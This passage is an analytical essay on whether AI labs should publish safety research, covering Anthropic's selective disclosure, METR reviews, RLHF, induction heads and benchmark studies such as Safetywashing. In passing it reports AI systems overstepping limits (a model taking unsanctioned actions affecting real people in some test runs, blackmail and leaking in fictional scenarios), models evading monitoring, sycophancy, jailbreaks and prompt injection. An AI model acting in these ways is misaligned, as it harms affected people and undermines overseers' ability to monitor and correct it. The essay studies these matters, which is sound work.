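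Publication alone therefore seems enough to get a safety technique adopted when it improves the product, but often not when it makes the product worse or more expensive. A lab can make adoption more likely by reducing those drawbacks. Governments or customers can do so by demanding the safety the technique provides, but they too need published evidence that it works.

### Choosing what to leave out

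Under a selective rule, the company that wrote the research also decides which parts the public sees. Matuschak thought Anthropic had said almost nothing about incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. Amodei has conceded part of this. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that, even with model documentation and risk reports running to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

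The omissions have mattered at least once. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of the August report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, though mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough. But examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to omit the examples, since a detailed account of how models evade monitoring could help someone evade it, but even a careful reader of the public report would have come away too confident in the monitoring.

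Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review and did neither. But it heavily redacted METR's November assessment of research acceleration, which raises a deeper problem for the selective rule. Evidence that AI is rapidly speeding up AI research is a warning that the public and governments need, but it may also show rivals how to get the same speed-up. A rule that withholds capabilities information will tend to withhold this warning, or at least the evidence for it.

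METR's terms reduced the problem by letting it publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders thus learned that a well-informed reviewer partly disagreed with the company, but they couldn't judge for themselves who was right.

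In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and by November it had begun working with them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators are supposed to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. This makes it harder to hide a problem, but outsiders still have no say in whether to release a useful safety technique, because the selective rule leaves that decision to Anthropic.

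### Commercial reasons for secrecy

A lab that withholds capabilities research for the sake of safety also keeps its trade secrets, so outsiders can't infer much about its motives from that half of the rule. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look worse than rival models. The newspaper also carried a denial that the company blocked papers about security flaws.

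Outsiders can't tell whether a lab is withholding a more efficient training method to slow a dangerous race or to win it. Suppressing an unflattering comparison is different, because it hides information about a model's weaknesses without slowing capabilities. If a company also withholds safety techniques that give it a commercial advantage, such as a cheaper way to make a model reliable, it prevents the adoption that selective publication is supposed to encourage.

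Publications that embarrass a lab are better evidence of its motives than ones that improve its reputation. Anthropic's constitution makes the company look thoughtful and does it little harm. Its reports of break-ins by its own models are more persuasive, though some did it more harm than others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a test in which its Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The UK institute had already made the incident public, so Anthropic would have gained little by staying silent. By contrast, the company found the four earlier incidents by searching its own records.

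## Can safety research be separated from capabilities research?

Anthropic's selective rule works only if its staff can tell safety research from capabilities research. If they publish a safety result that also helps people build more powerful models, they speed up AI development. If they class a useful safety technique as capabilities research because it also improves the product, they withhold it from other developers. MIRI chose secrecy largely because it doubted that anyone could tell the two apart early enough. RLHF and interpretability are good test cases because researchers published both as safety work, and others then found commercial or technical uses for the results.

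### RLHF and the success of ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017. Most machine learning researchers he talked to at the time thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. Christiano wanted to show that it could be done and then move on to a harder problem: people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. He hoped to solve that with methods like debate. Those methods also train a model on expensive judgements, so he thought researchers needed to get RLHF working first.

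By early 2023 OpenAI had used RLHF in ChatGPT, and some safety researchers thought developing it had done more harm than good. Christiano defended the work, arguing that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also expected the few safety researchers in the field to add little to capabilities by accident. He guessed, calling the estimate "wild", that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic also counted RLHF as alignment research.

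A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed most of this to RLHF, which they considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Christiano disagreed, saying that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT was easy to use and built for conversation. He thought it amazed people mainly because they hadn't noticed the earlier progress, which they would have discovered by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

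Christiano and the critic disagreed less than the $10 billion figure suggests. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was a 2–5% increase, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Both guesses are about the effect of the whole product, and RLHF can be responsible for only part of that effect.

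It's hard to say how large a part RLHF played. OpenAI had tuned one earlier model on highly rated answers and trained its successor with RLHF, and in comparisons Christiano had seen, the successor was only modestly better. But the two may have differed in other ways, and average quality may matter less to a company than how a chatbot behaves when people provoke it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for its hostility to users. The critic believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and took its hostility as a sign that a commercial chatbot needs the method, but Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

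RLHF can also raise capability directly, but the effect depends on the model's size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which RLHF lowered the general performance of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) but improved that of models with 13 and 52 billion. A lab that had tested for capability gains only on a small model would have concluded that RLHF lowers capability.

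Another commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work may have done as little good as harm. Christiano answered that doing it sooner let safety researchers start sooner on what came next. But he admitted that this had gone worse than he expected, because debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had thought. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and worked on something better suited to small models. This weakens his defence more than the argument over investment does, because the head start was useful only if safety researchers could use it.

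### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

RLHF changes how a model behaves, so companies understandably found it valuable. Interpretability researchers mostly study models that already exist, and their findings contribute to capabilities work less directly. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published a study of induction heads, small components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Captain" and makes the word that followed it, "Okafor", more likely to come next.

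Induction heads depend on attention, the operation that lets a transformer (the standard design for language models) compare each word with the words before it. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the work. In December 2022 another group of researchers proposed an alternative called H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos, which relies mainly on state space models, which keep a running summary of the text. For a text of length n, H3's computation grows as n log n, so doubling the text slightly more than doubles the work.

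A running summary can lose details that attention would look up. The H3 researchers studied this problem with a task in which a model sees pairs of items and must later recall the partner of one of them. They used Anthropic's account of induction heads to sketch how a small attention model could solve the task, and designed H3 to solve it too. The researchers behind Hyena, a successor to H3, also credited interpretability work as an inspiration.

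Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, thought H3 was weak evidence that publishing interpretability research does harm. In 2023 he knew of no improvement inspired by interpretability that had contributed to the best models, or that had kept its advantage as models grew. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks eventually perform worse than simpler designs with more computing power, though attention is one of the few exceptions. But he didn't think this made everything safe to publish. Because so few of these ideas last, one harmless case is weak evidence that the next will be harmless, and a single idea that did last could have a very large effect.

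People who want to show that interpretability is useful have a reason to play up the same connection. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field partly by listing improvements it led to, including H3, a later state space model called BASED, and a record-setting image classifier from 2013. Nobody has measured how much the induction heads study sped up work on H3, whose designers might have found the same weakness just by testing state space models on recall.

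Worries about H3 had helped prompt a proposal by Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another alignment researcher, to judge each result by how easily it would advance alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities. They suggested sharing a basic insight into how neural networks work with a few trusted people first, because it might change how everyone designs or trains models. A method for detecting whether a model represents some concept is less risky, and one more example of a known mechanism carries hardly any risk. Researchers could also choose something between a private document and a conference paper, such as a post on a forum where many readers care about alignment. Their proposal would keep far less research private than the closed community Soares proposed that year.

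The test is easiest to apply in the cases where it makes the least difference. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that the better an interpretability tool is for alignment, the more it will also help capabilities, since both benefit from understanding the model. Under their test, the induction heads study would probably have counted as a basic insight and been shared only with trusted people at first, so outside researchers who wanted to extend it for safety would also have had to wait. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought researchers should consider the question when choosing a project, and usually pick a different one if the results would be harmful to publish. He was also wary of secrecy in a young field that still had so much to learn.

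The findings that worried people most in 2023 now seem less likely to come soon. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work, which has proven difficult. The team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

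This should make some publication decisions easier. In the debate over H3, one commenter argued that research aimed at a model's values would mostly help alignment, while open-ended study of the architecture would mostly help capabilities. A detector for hidden intentions is the more targeted kind. But Anthropic's team also studies how models generalise from their training, and those findings would also be useful to anyone trying to train a better model.

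### How *Safetywashing* measured the overlap

Both disputes depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took a more statistical approach. They asked whether the models that do best on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of safety, are just the most capable models. Where that is so, a company can build a more capable model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

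They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects like mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models. This sum, called the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variance in the benchmark scores, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. For example, a small Qwen model scored −7.56 and a much larger Mixtral model scored 4.85.

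For each safety benchmark, they then compared the models' safety scores with their capabilities scores, arranging every test so that a higher score meant a safer model. They used Spearman's correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If n models have no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

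ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety, so the two rankings are the same except that two pairs of neighbours are swapped. The differences in rank are 1, −1, 0, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with them therefore resembles another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

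| Benchmark or measure | What a higher score means | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attempts to get round its refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
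| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, and the other figures are correlations with the capabilities score. Around half the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability.

The MT-Bench result helps explain why people argue about RLHF. People like answers from capable models, so a method that trains for their approval can score well on "alignment" by making the model more capable. Sycophancy, by contrast, was worse in more capable models, which were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models grow. By the same reasoning, a lab does more good by publishing a remedy for sycophancy than a method for raising TruthfulQA scores, which would probably rise anyway.

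How closely a safety measure tracks capabilities can depend as much on the formula as on the subject. Ren and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, another standard measure, and found a 95.5% correlation between that score and accuracy. Suppose one model is 50% confident in every answer and right half the time, and another is 90% confident and right nine times in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the part of the Brier score that depends on accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets a better score even though neither is better at judging its own uncertainty.

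Sorting research by its name or stated purpose is therefore risky. For most of the areas they tested, Ren and colleagues wrote plausible arguments for and against treating the area as separate from capabilities, and found that these arguments were poor guides to the measured correlation. Warnings from a benchmark's designers didn't help much either. Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's designers had included that part only for comparison and it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

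### What the correlations leave open

Ren and colleagues compared models with each other, but they didn't measure whether publishing a safety technique raises capabilities. That would require applying the technique to one model, testing its general ability before and after, and then seeing whether other developers used the publication to build stronger models. The result could differ from the benchmark's correlation with capabilities. Capable models may do well on a truthfulness test, for instance, even if a particular technique for reducing falsehoods adds nothing to capability. A remedy for sycophancy might make training cheaper. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their results can't settle the argument about H3.

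Some of the correlations are also uncertain. If the rankings of the 26 models were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as the weakest jailbreak result, −28.4%, would still occur about one time in six. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the sycophancy figure.

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only known risks with predetermined triggers. Most also reduced safety to a pass rate, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A lab could improve its score on many of these tests without doing much to prevent the failures that would hurt people most.

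### A 2026 audit of safety tests for agents

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and correlations can change as models do. Canale's survey includes an earlier finding that the largest models were the least truthful, but by 2024 more capable models did better on TruthfulQA. Companies also increasingly use models as agents, which take actions with software tools. In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues audited four safety benchmarks for agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

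The R-Judge benchmark tests whether a model can read records of what agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, though only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to draw a conclusion. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA.

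The results for R-Judge depended heavily on the scoring. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, and its correlation with capability was 0.71 as measured by MMLU and 0.49 by GPQA. These correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.07 when the score counted only how often a model correctly recognised safe records. The benchmark's official score had a more basic flaw, because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

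Wang and colleagues also tested models in situations outside the four benchmarks. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation with capability was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Both changes were uncertain enough that they might be due to chance.

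The 2024 pattern holds only in part. More capable models are still better at recognising danger, much as they showed more moral knowledge on ETHICS, and the results still depend heavily on the choice of metric. But the negative correlation for jailbreaks didn't reappear, and four benchmarks are too few to check whether about half of all safety tests correlate with capability. The audit was exploratory and ran each model once per benchmark. Its small samples could also mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to do worse at recognising safe records, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02.

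Models with similar capability scores often behaved very differently. Among the more capable models, the share of decisions in which a model avoided blackmail and leaking ranged from 1% to 100%. Some of the variation correlated with which company made the model, though Wang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the company's methods caused it. If they did, the developers of the worst-behaved models could have made them much safer without first making them more capable, and could have learned from the developers of the best-behaved ones.
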